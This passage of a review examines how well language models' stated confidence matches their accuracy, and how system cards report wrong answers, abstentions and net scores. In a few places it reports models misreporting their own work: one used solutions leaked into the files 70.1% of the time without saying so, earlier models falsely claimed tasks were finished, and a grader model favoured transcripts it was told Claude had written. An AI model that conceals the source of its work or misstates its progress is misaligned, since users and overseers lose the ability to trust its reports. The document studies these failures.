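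HLE shares SimpleQA's selection problem. A question went to human review only if several frontier models had failed it or, if it was multiple-choice, had done no better than guessing. Phan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a calibrated model should notice when a question is beyond it. That's a fair standard for a product, and the 2026 models still fall short of it even though they played no part in filtering the original questions. But because of the filtering, a model's calibration error on HLE reflects how it behaves on unusually hard questions, and its calibration on ordinary ones could be far better.

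HLE also contains wrong answer keys, and a confident right answer that the key marks wrong counts as overconfidence. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) found that only 668 of the 2,500 questions were sound as published. They repaired 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average on the corrected version. If the models' confidence stayed the same, the correction would narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy by about that much, so bad keys probably explain less than half of a calibration error of 40% or 50%. The team used several frontier models to flag suspicious questions, which could bias the repairs toward the answers models give, though human experts made the final decisions.

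Kalai and colleagues object to Phan and colleagues' use of high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. One that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%, but someone who ignores confidence scores would much rather use it.

### Independent tests of 2026 models

Developers publish few calibration results for their released models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found capability and safety results in all of them but calibration results in none. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases. The only exception they name is OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Most of what is known about calibration in current products therefore comes from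 outside testers, whose results vary widely by task.

Difficulty explains part of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found overconfidence on average, more of it on hard tasks, and underconfidence on the easiest ones. This pattern occurs when confidence changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions. For example, a model that always states 80% confidence is 30 points overconfident on questions it gets right half the time and 15 points underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time. A test made of hard questions will therefore mostly find overconfidence.

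*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to grade the stated confidence of 15 frontier models. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random with calibrated confidence.

The best recent results come from a test of whether models can spot AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models available in June were overconfident. Llama 4 Maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5%, but it was right 58.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Matching averages don't establish calibration, since overconfidence on some answers can cancel underconfidence on others, but the Brier scores also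 support the improvement. On this measure, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.073 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.070, compared with 0.098 for the best June model and 0.437 for Maverick. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra did far worse on open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked it to pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and to give its probability of success on each. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it succeeded on 10.3%, with an ECE of 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09.

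Letting the model choose the problems doesn't bias this result the way filtering by failure does, because a calibrated model that selects only problems it rates above 50% should still solve them at the rates it states. Unlike in SimpleQA, the model forecast its success before attempting the problem. This forecast is closer to P(IK), which Anthropic trained its base models to predict in 2022, than to confidence in a finished answer.

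In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, a study that compared ChatGPT with people, ChatGPT also overestimated how many questions it would answer correctly, and it didn't lower its estimate after answering them. It predicted 22.69, got 16.30, and afterwards estimated 22.92. People predicted 17.96 on average, got 15.45, and lowered their estimate to 16.72 afterwards, so they learned something about their performance from doing the task.

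Some models are underconfident even on difficult tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the person who wrote a text and stated their confidence. The Claude models' stated confidence was lower than their accuracy, and 0.3% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's named the wrong person with 80% confidence or more. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was overconfident, stating 43% confidence on average but naming the right person 5% of the time. These figures leave out refusals, so a model that declined the texts it found hardest would look better than one that answered every time.

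*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies on questions, some with the relevant evidence buried. The models often stated 90% to 100% confidence but were right much less often than that, which is the stronger evidence of poor calibration. They also stated confidence above 80% in 120 of their 167 wrong answers to the questions with buried evidence, but that figure alone doesn't show poor calibration, because even a well-calibrated model makes some mistakes at high confidence.

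### Whether post-training helps stated confidence

None of these tests can show whether preference training made the models better or worse at stating their confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's calibration error on HLE could come from its pretraining, instruction tuning, later reinforcement learning or the prompt. Comparing successive releases doesn't help much, because developers change all of these at once, and accuracy changes too.

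Post-training could plausibly help models state their confidence accurately. Even if preference training pushes token probabilities toward certainty, a model trained to follow instructions might still be able to report its reliability as a percentage. The best-known evidence comes from Tian and colleagues, who compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B. They found that RLHF generally made the probabilities less well calibrated, but that the chat model's stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling on all three tests, even with a single guess. They describe this as reversing some of the damage.

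Asking models to state their confidence only partly reversed the calibration loss. On trivia questions, asking Llama-2-70B-Chat for one guess and a probability cut its ECE from 0.151 to 0.071, but also made its confidence less useful for deciding which answers to trust. Tian and colleagues measured this by keeping only the most confident answers and averaging accuracy over every possible cutoff. That average fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Temperature scaling can correct uniformly exaggerated confidence but can't restore a lost ranking, so some users would be better off with confidence estimated from samples, despite its worse calibration. GPT-4's average fell only from 0.950 to 0.937 on the same test, and rose on TruthfulQA.

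More importantly, Tian and colleagues never asked the base model for a percentage, so they showed that stated confidence was better than token probabilities in a trained model, but not that training improved stated confidence. For example, if training raised the error of token probabilities from 0.05 to 0.30 and the error of stated confidence from 0.15 to 0.20, stated confidence would be the better measure after training even though training had made it worse.

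Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the missing comparison on the six pairs of open-weight models described earlier. They asked the models to state their confidence in MMLU answers as a percentage, and post-training raised the ECE in every pair. The average rose from 0.39 in the base models to 0.55 in the post-trained models without a chat template, and to 0.61 with one. Calibration also got worse in every pair when the models expressed their confidence in phrases.

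Their results also disagree with Tian's on whether stated percentages are better calibrated than letter probabilities. In the post-trained models with the chat template, the average ECE was 0.61 for stated percentages and 0.22 for letter probabilities. Tian and colleagues had models rate an answer of their own, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate every option. A model that approves of any answer in its own earlier message will do very badly on the second task but could still do well on the first. The MMLU figures are therefore good evidence that post-training made these models more likely to accept proposed answers, but weaker evidence about the calibration of the percentage a user would see next to an answer the model chose itself.

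## What system cards report: wrong answers, abstentions and net scores

A developer can test its model at every stage of training, so it could publish a comparison of calibration before and after preference training, which outside testers can't make. The natural place for it is the system card, the report on a model's tests, limits and risks that a developer publishes with the model. OpenAI included such a comparison in its 2023 report on GPT-4. System cards since then have mostly reported how many factual questions the model got right, got wrong and declined to answer.

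In the usual version of this test, the model answers short questions from memory, without web search. A grader, often another language model, compares each response with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or an abstention. Grading doesn't require a measure of the model's confidence, so the method works on any model. It also measures how often the model gives false answers, which users care about.

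### From confidence to counts

Anthropic used this method in its March 2024 card for the Claude 3 models. One of the tests, 100Q-Hard, consists of obscure questions that earlier Claude models tended to answer with dubious or false information. Anthropic sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and unsure. Claude 3 Opus got 46.5% right, almost twice the figure for Claude 2.1, and gave fewer wrong answers. It could have improved in both ways just by knowing more, without being any better than Claude 2.1 at recognizing what it didn't know.

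OpenAI's April 2025 system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, reports results on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. It gives each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate", which in this card is the share of all questions answered wrongly. The abstention columns below are 100% minus both figures.

| Model | PersonQA right | PersonQA wrong | PersonQA abstained | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA abstained |
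|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 gave more right answers than the older o1 and twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both true and false. Out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 that o1 would have declined, adding 12 right answers and 17 wrong ones. If the two models did equally well on the questions that both answered, roughly 41% of the additional answers were right. That assumption favors o1, because o3 probably knew some things that o1 didn't.

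OpenAI published a clearer example later in 2025, when it announced Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination. OpenAI compared o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a newer model of similar accuracy, on SimpleQA.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Share of given answers that were right | 24% | 46% |

The figures for o4-mini differ slightly from those in its own system card. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would put o4-mini first. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 51 more than o4-mini did. It gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones, so it was very good at picking out the questions it would have gotten wrong. Because the two models are about equally accurate, a difference in knowledge can't explain this result, though it could for Claude 3 Opus.

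Even this comparison doesn't measure calibration, because OpenAI's figures don't include the models' confidence in their answers. o4-mini could have been perfectly calibrated if it had stated 24% confidence in every answer, while GPT-5-thinking-mini could have been overconfident by 44 points if it had stated 90% confidence in every answer it gave.

### How Anthropic came to call a net score calibration

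Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organizations, combines correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions into a net score. Anthropic describes the ideal behavior as answering correctly when confident and abstaining otherwise, and points out that a model that often guesses will collect both right and wrong answers. The net score is therefore the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, with abstentions counting as zero.

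Anthropic reported net scores on three English-language tests:

- 100Q-Hard, which by then was an internal set of difficult questions written by people
- SimpleQA Verified, Google's revision of OpenAI's SimpleQA
- AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 topics in economically important fields

Claude Mythos Preview had the highest net scores of the Claude models in the comparison, which Anthropic described as "indicating better calibration than previous models".

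Anthropic also computed net scores on ECLeKTic, a Google dataset in 12 languages. Google drew each question from a Wikipedia article that existed in only one of those languages, then translated the question into the other 11. To answer a question in Korean about something it learned only in Italian, a model must transfer knowledge between languages. A model that can't do this and abstains scores zero on the Korean version, even if it judges its own limits perfectly. Anthropic's previous card used only the questions in their original language, so the net scores in the two cards aren't comparable.

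Several other tests in the card's honesty section check whether a model is consistent with itself. One uses invented concepts and theories. Anthropic asks whether a concept exists, and then asks a question that assumes it does, such as how people typically apply it. A model counts as dishonest if it rejects the concept in the first case but treats it as real in the second. MASK, a public benchmark, elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. Mythos Preview was the most consistent model on the invented concepts, and on MASK it tied with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 for the highest honesty rate.

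These tests come closer than a net score to measuring a model's confidence, because they compare two statements from the same model and would detect a contradiction between them. But those statements can be consistent and still false, and neither test measures how confident the model was.

The last two tests cover what Anthropic calls input hallucinations, in which a model invents something about its own situation. In one set of 500 prompts, the user asks the model to run code or read a file when it has no tool for doing so. In another 500, something is missing, such as an attachment that the user mentions but didn't send. Earlier models often made up the output of nonexistent tools, while Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. It had the lowest hallucination rate in both sets. Anthropic warns that the rate for Claude Opus 4.6 is inflated because the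 company chose prompts on which that model tended to hallucinate. The same selection effect makes SimpleQA unfair to the models used to filter its questions.

### Why a net score does not measure calibration

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It gets 70 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 10, so its net score is 70 − 20 = 50. The table shows four sets of confidences the model could have given with the same 90 answers.

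| Confidence in the 90 answers | ECE | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% in every answer | 0.22 | 50 |
| 78% in every answer | 0.00 | 50 |
| 90% in 60 answers (54 right), 53% in 30 answers (16 right) | 0.00 | 50 |
| 50% in every answer | 0.28 | 50 |

The model in the first row is badly overconfident, and the one in the last row is badly underconfident. The second and third are both calibrated, but only the third's confidence helps show which answers to check. The net score doesn't distinguish these models, because it depends only on whether the model answered and whether it was right.

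A net score can also rise because a model knows more. Below, a later model beats an earlier one by 35 points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Wrong answers as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60% |
| Later model | 75 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 80% |
| Cautious model | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% |

The earlier model couldn't answer 50 of the questions and abstained on 20 of them. The later model couldn't answer 25 and abstained on only 5. The later model is worse at identifying questions it can't answer, but it has half as many of them, so its net score is higher. The cautious model gives no wrong answers but still scores lower than the later model. Mythos Preview was a large advance in capability over Anthropic's earlier models, so greater knowledge could explain some or all of its lead.

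The net score rewards good decisions about when to answer. Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that answers when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and otherwise abstains, will score higher. The net scores of o4-mini (−51) and GPT-5-thinking-mini (−4) illustrate this. But a model can lose points either because its confidence is inaccurate or because it weighs mistakes differently from the score. A model that abstains whenever it is less than 90% sure will lose points under this rule, even if its confidence is perfectly accurate and its users would prefer its caution. Kalai and colleagues propose explicit confidence targets, which would avoid this problem by stating the penalty in the question.

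### Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic ran its honesty tests on the Mythos version. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports factual accuracy on one test, the public part of AA-Omniscience, which covers 41 topics. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error, and above every other Claude model.

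Many different results would produce a net score of 0.57.

| Abstained | Right | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 79% |
| 10% | 73.5% | 16.5% | 82% |
| 20% | 68.5% | 11.5% | 86% |
| 30% | 63.5% | 6.5% | 91% |

A person who relies on the answers would be wrong about one time in five with the model in the first row and one time in eleven with the model in the last. Anthropic also charts the three grades separately, which helps readers see such differences. In that chart, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI had seen the same change between o1 and o3.

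Here too, the net scores say something about the additional answers. Suppose Mythos 5.1 answers x more questions than Mythos 5, gets a share a of them right, and does equally well on the rest. Its net score then changes by

x × a − x × (1 − a) = x(2a − 1)

The two models had almost the same net score, so a must be close to one half. For example, if Mythos 5.1 answered 10 more questions out of every 100 and its net score fell by one point, it got 4.5 of those 10 right and 5.5 wrong. The net score does not account for whether users check the answers. An answer with about a 50% chance of being right may be better than nothing for a user who can easily check it, but it is probably worse than an admission of ignorance for one who acts on it without checking.

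On a test of 600 questions, a net score near 0.57 would have a margin of error of about six points, so a small difference between two models could easily be due to chance. The change in abstentions is better evidence that the models behave differently, because Anthropic saw it directly in the grades.

In April, Anthropic took higher net scores as a sign of better calibration. Its September card more accurately calls the same measure a "net accuracy score" and makes no claim about calibration.

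The rest of the September honesty section covers three other kinds of behavior. Mythos 5.1 had a lower honesty rate on MASK than any Claude model since Mythos Preview, based on 904 prompts. The rate fell because the model was more willing to comply when the system prompt, the text a business or developer uses to set up the model, told it to argue that the moon landing was a hoax or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognized that the claim was false and judged it harmless. A test of factual recall wouldn't detect this problem, because the model wasn't mistaken about the facts.

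Anthropic also gave the model coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, and checked whether it told the user where the answer came from. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. A user who sees a working fix in such a case can't tell that the model found it instead of working it out, so the fix is a poor guide to how the model will do on the next problem.

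In an automated audit, however, Mythos 5.1 invented things about its inputs much less often than earlier models, and it less often claimed to have finished a task that it hadn't. Two investigator models ran about 4,100 investigations of Mythos 5.1, most of them made up of many conversations, and graders scored its behavior. The rate of false answers from memory rose in the same release, so a single "hallucination" figure would not have shown that the two rates moved in opposite directions.

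### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that built AA-Omniscience, runs it on models from all the main developers. The test is one of ten in version 4.3.2 of the company's Intelligence Index, as its *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* shows. This partly answers the complaint by Kalai and colleagues that the tests developers compete on give no credit for admitting ignorance, because at least one prominent ranking now includes a test that penalizes wrong answers.

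AA-Omniscience produces three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The AA-Omniscience Index balances right answers against wrong ones, much as Anthropic's net score does. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

For the model with 70 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, the rate is 20/30, or 67%, because the calculation leaves out right answers. This rate is in the last column of the table comparing the earlier, later and cautious models.

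A model can lead on accuracy but do poorly on the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had the highest accuracy and index score of all the models tested. It ranked 15th on the non-hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic's own results are consistent with the model's lead on accuracy and the index, since no Claude model has beaten the net score of Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

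It would be a mistake to read the ranking as showing that 14 models gave users fewer wrong answers. Consider two hypothetical models.

| | Knowledgeable model | Limited model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 40 |
| Wrong | 15 | 20 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Net score | 65 | 20 |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 33% |
| Chance that a given answer is wrong | 16% | 33% |

The knowledgeable model has more than twice the hallucination rate of the limited one, but it gives fewer wrong answers, and each answer it gives is half as likely to be wrong. A user who asks the same mix of questions would be better off with it. The hallucination rate is more useful to someone who wants to know how a model behaves at the edge of its knowledge, for example because they plan to ask questions harder than those in the test.

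The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. It is zero for a model that declines every question and 100% for a model that answers every question, even if the latter states an accurate probability with each answer.

Developers also use the same name for different quantities. OpenAI's hallucination rate of 33% for o3 on PersonQA is a share of all questions. By the Artificial Analysis formula, it would be 33/41, or about 80%, and o1's rate would rise from 16% to about 30%. On SimpleQA, the formula gives 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini, a wider gap than the one between their net scores. A reader who compares two companies' hallucination rates without checking the denominators could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

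### Error rates in conversations

Short factual questions resemble only a small part of what people ask chatbots. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI also measured errors in long answers to prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, with web search available. Another model with web access picked out the factual claims in each answer and checked them. OpenAI reported that the share of claims that were false was 65% lower for GPT-5's reasoning version than for o3, and that the share of answers with a major factual error was 78% lower.

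This tells users more about the product they will use, but it measures calibration less directly than SimpleQA does, because search can correct the answers of a poorly calibrated model. The share of false claims also depends on how much a model writes. An answer with 10 claims and one error has an error rate of 10%, and adding 10 obvious truths halves the rate without removing the error. Adding true claims doesn't lower the share of answers with a major error, which is a good reason to report both figures. Neither shows whether the model expressed doubt about its false claims.

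*GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz's review of the system card, reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5, released in 2026, for hallucinations on real conversations that users had flagged. These conversations are a demanding test because they contain mistakes that mattered to somebody, but they are less reliable for comparing a new model with the one that produced the flagged answers. As with SimpleQA, choosing prompts on which the older model failed makes that model look worse than it is, so a newer model can seem to have improved when it hasn't. Generating new answers from both models would remove much of this bias, but the older model's persistent errors would still be overrepresented.

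Google's November 2025 evaluation table for Gemini 3 Pro gives the model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified as 72.1%, but doesn't separate the remaining 27.9% into wrong answers and abstentions. When Artificial Analysis tested the model on AA-Omniscience that month, it had the highest accuracy so far, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 53 correctly and about 41 wrongly, and declined about 6. It abstained unusually rarely on questions it didn't get right, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show.

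In the same month, xAI reported two error rates when it announced Grok 4.1. On a sample of information-seeking questions from xAI's own users, the rate fell from about 12% for an earlier fast model to about 4% for Grok 4.1. On FActScore, a public test that asks for biographies of 500 people and checks the individual facts in them, it fell from about 10% to about 3%. Like OpenAI, xAI measured false statements in finished answers, and the improvement could come from better knowledge, better use of search, more caution or all of these.

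The table sets out what these reports measured.

| Report | Test | Figures published |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Part of MMLU | Accuracy at each confidence level, before and after post-training |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 (2024) | 100Q-Hard and other factual questions | Right, wrong and unsure |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (2025) | PersonQA, SimpleQA | Right and wrong, as shares of all questions |
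| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Prompts like those in ChatGPT traffic | False claims; answers with a major error |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | SimpleQA Verified | Accuracy |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 (2025) | User questions, FActScore | Error rates |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview (2026) | 100Q-Hard, SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience, ECLeKTic | Net scores |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | AA-Omniscience, public part | Net score; right, wrong and abstained |

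Only the GPT-4 result uses the model's confidence. That fits the review by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, who found no calibration results in the reports for nine more recent releases.

### Other uses of the word "calibrated"

Two Anthropic cards use the word "calibrated" for judgments that involve neither a confidence nor a count. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic tested how well the model follows its constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. An investigator model held about 1,000 conversations designed to make the model choose between the constitution's guidance and a more generic response. A version of Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each conversation from −3 to +3 on 15 dimensions. The honesty dimension covers whether the model is truthful, calibrated and non-deceptive, among other things.

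A grader can judge from one conversation whether a model hedged where a careful expert would, but establishing whether the model is calibrated takes many answers. Anthropic also acknowledges that the scores may inherit the grader's biases, and that a model may score well only because it reasons like its grader. Anthropic found some evidence of favoritism in newer models when it had Mythos 5.1 grade identical transcripts. The scores were 0.1 points higher on a 10-point scale when Mythos 5.1 was told that Claude had written them.

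The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, describes trials in which teams of specialists used the model to plan scientific work. Anthropic found it highly capable at reviewing literature but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). The model tended to overestimate how original a minor variation on existing work was. This is overconfidence in the ordinary sense, in a kind of judgment that short factual questions would not test. But the finding rests on the impressions of people who read the model's work, so we can't tell from it how large the error was or whether it had grown since the previous model.

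## Training remedies that developers describe

System cards report how often a model answers wrongly, but few explain the training meant to prevent wrong answers. Developers' accounts of that training range from a table of reward values to a single sentence stating a goal. Of the accounts discussed below, only OpenAI's account of GPT-4 comes with calibration figures from before and after post-training, and they show that calibration got worse.

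### Rewards that put a price on confidence

John Schulman made the most precise proposal in a 2023 talk at UC Berkeley, which the technology news site The Decoder summarized. Schulman co-founded OpenAI, was still working there at the time, and led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke reported for UC Berkeley.

Schulman started from a flaw in instruction tuning. Suppose the example answers include "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the model saw this fact in pretraining, it learns to give answers it knows, but otherwise it learns to give answers it has no basis for. Bad examples can also teach a model to withhold things it knows. The people who write the examples can't reliably avoid either problem, because they can't tell what a particular model knows.

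Examples written by another model have the same flaw. Schulman predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would make things up more often. Zhu and colleagues later found that training on Alpaca's data harmed LLaMA-7B's calibration more than training on conversations written by volunteers. This fits Schulman's prediction, though Zhu and colleagues suspected that the cause was Alpaca's repetitive responses.

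In his remedy, a model learns from example answers how to express doubt, question a premise or admit an error, and learns through reinforcement learning when to do so. He illustrated the reinforcement learning with a reward for each kind of answer.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right, stated firmly | 1 |
| Right, hedged | 0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −2 |
| Wrong, stated firmly | −4 |

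If a model is 40% sure of its answer, stating it firmly scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2 on average, and hedging scores 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 2 = −1. Saying "I don't know" scores zero, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, guessing would score 0.4 on average and abstaining would score zero.

With confidence c, a firm answer earns 5c − 4 on average and a hedged one earns exactly half that, 2.5c − 2. Both break even at 80% confidence. Above 80%, the firm answer earns more than the hedged one. Below 80%, "I don't know" earns more than either, so a model that was 79% sure would learn to withhold its answer. Hedging is therefore never the best choice under these values, even though the ranking includes hedged answers.

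The same ranking can lead to very different behavior. In the next table, only the reward for a hedged wrong answer changes, and the ranking stays the same.

| Reward for a hedged wrong answer | Abstain below | Hedge | Answer firmly above |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 80% | Never | 80% |
| −1 | 67% | 67% to 86% | 86% |
| −0.5 | 50% | 50% to 88% | 88% |
| −0.25 | 33% | 33% to 88% | 88% |

At 40% confidence, the model should hedge only in the last row, where hedging earns 0.05 on average. So if a developer adopted Schulman's ranking without publishing the values, readers could not predict what the model does when it is unsure.

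This kind of reward should make a model better at deciding when to answer, because a model that misjudges its chances loses points. It doesn't train the model to distinguish an 85% chance of being right from a 99% chance, since the firm answer is best in both cases. It also wouldn't restore calibrated token probabilities, because the average reward is still linear in each response's probability, so training still favors putting all the probability on the best response. A model trained perfectly on Schulman's reward values could look as overconfident as GPT-4 did in OpenAI's plots.

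Schulman thought the method was fairly straightforward for short questions and much harder for the long answers people usually want from ChatGPT. Long answers are rarely entirely wrong. A hundred lines of code may contain one error, and it is not obvious which of the five rewards the answer should get.

OpenAI's reward model was a further obstacle because it learned from comparisons. It could predict which of two answers a person would prefer but gave no effective signal of how much better that answer was, and Schulman's values depend on that difference. If people almost always choose "I don't know" over a firm wrong answer, and almost always choose a clear explanation over a clumsy one, a reward model trained on those choices will score the two gaps as about the same size. Raters also lack the information to check many claims, and Schulman said that RLHF therefore rewards "what's convincing,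 what sounds right". He suggested using other AI models to help with training, partly because human labelers were struggling to keep up.

Schulman offered his values as an illustration, and OpenAI has not said that it trained a released model on them.

### Refusals based on what the model gets wrong

Meta's Llama 3 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes a way around the problem that labelers can't see what a model knows. Meta's principle was that post-training should teach a model to recognize what it knows instead of adding new facts. Its method, which it calls knowledge probing, has six steps:

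1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several responses to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each response is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each response is.
6. Where the responses are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

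Meta then trains the model on the resulting data so that it answers questions it knows about and declines those it is unsure of. The informativeness check presumably separates specific false claims from vague replies, which may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

Kadavath and colleagues built the labels for P(IK) much as Meta did, by sampling a model's answers and checking them. Their labels preserved the share of right answers, while Meta's procedure labels each question only as refuse or don't refuse, and assigns refusal only when that share is at the bottom of the scale.

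Meta doesn't give the number of responses it samples or define "consistently", but to illustrate the effect, suppose it samples eight and writes a refusal only if all eight are wrong. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time would get a refusal in 43% of cases (0.9⁸). At 30%, the figure is about 6%, and at 50% it is 0.4%. A model that learned these labels well would abstain when it had almost no chance of being correct, but would still guess when its chance was 30%. Under Schulman's values, it would abstain whenever its chance was below 80%.

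The procedure needs no human labeling, so Meta could apply it to a huge number of passages. One weakness is that the same model writes the question, answers it and grades the answers. Another is that the passage itself may be false. Meta acknowledges this second problem and collected a limited set of human-labeled data on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Meta didn't report whether any of this improved calibration. Its post-training benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, code, multilingual ability, tool use and long documents, but none counts abstentions or compares confidence with accuracy. On MMLU, Meta gives only average accuracy across subjects, with the model writing out its answer.

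In independent tests on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that both Llama 3.1 models, which Meta's report covers, were less well calibrated after post-training, even without the chat template. Knowledge probing therefore didn't prevent calibration loss on multiple-choice questions, though it may have reduced the loss. It may have helped more with written answers, where a model has an obvious opportunity to decline. To test these possibilities, researchers outside Meta would need a version of Llama 3 trained without the refusals.

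Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a judge model that checks each sentence of a response for factual claims that the context, such as documents or tool results, doesn't support. Moonshot uses the judge's verdicts as a reward. This discourages a model from inventing what a document contains, but it doesn't help when the model must answer from memory, because the judge has no text to check against.

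DeepSeek came closer to rewarding accurate self-assessment in its November 2025 report on DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes mathematical proofs. After each proof, the model assesses its own work and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1, and a separate verifier model also scores the proof. About three quarters of the reward depends on the verifier's score, and about a quarter on the quality of the self-assessment, which includes how close the model's own score is to the verifier's. The model therefore gets more reward for giving a bad proof a low score than for giving the same proof full marks.

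If the reward for a match is 1 minus the gap between the model's score for its own proof and the actual score, it trains the model to give the more likely verdict instead of the probability that the proof is right. When a model thinks its proof has a 40% chance of full marks and will otherwise score zero, giving itself a zero earns 0.6 on average, against 0.5 for a middling score and 0.4 for full marks. A model that is 60% sure does best to claim full marks, and so does one that is 99% sure. This is not a proper scoring rule, but squaring the gap would make it one. DeepSeek judged the result by performance in mathematics competitions, which doesn't show whether the model's self-assessments were calibrated.

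### OpenAI's training against factual errors

The GPT-4 report of 2023 is OpenAI's oldest and most detailed account. It distinguishes errors about the world from errors about material in the conversation, such as a summary that adds a detail that isn't in the article. To address the first kind, OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as not factual, collected additional human comparisons of answers, and used those comparisons to train the reward model.

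For the second kind, GPT-4 generated the comparisons. It answered a prompt, listed any made-up claims in its answer, and rewrote the answer without them. If it then found no made-up claims in the new version, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a pair for the reward model. Otherwise, the process was repeated up to five times. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding errors about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding errors about the conversation.

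He and colleagues found that the effect of preference training depends on what separates the preferred response from the rejected one. By that standard, the GPT-4 pairs are well designed, because the two responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they contain invented claims. A reward model trained on them is less likely to learn that people like a confident tone. But the pairs contain no information about GPT-4's confidence in its claims, so they don't train it to keep its probabilities in line with its accuracy.

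OpenAI trained GPT-4 specifically against false statements and reduced them, but its own plots show that the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answer letters became much less calibrated. The plots don't show that the factuality training caused this, since it was one part of a larger training process.

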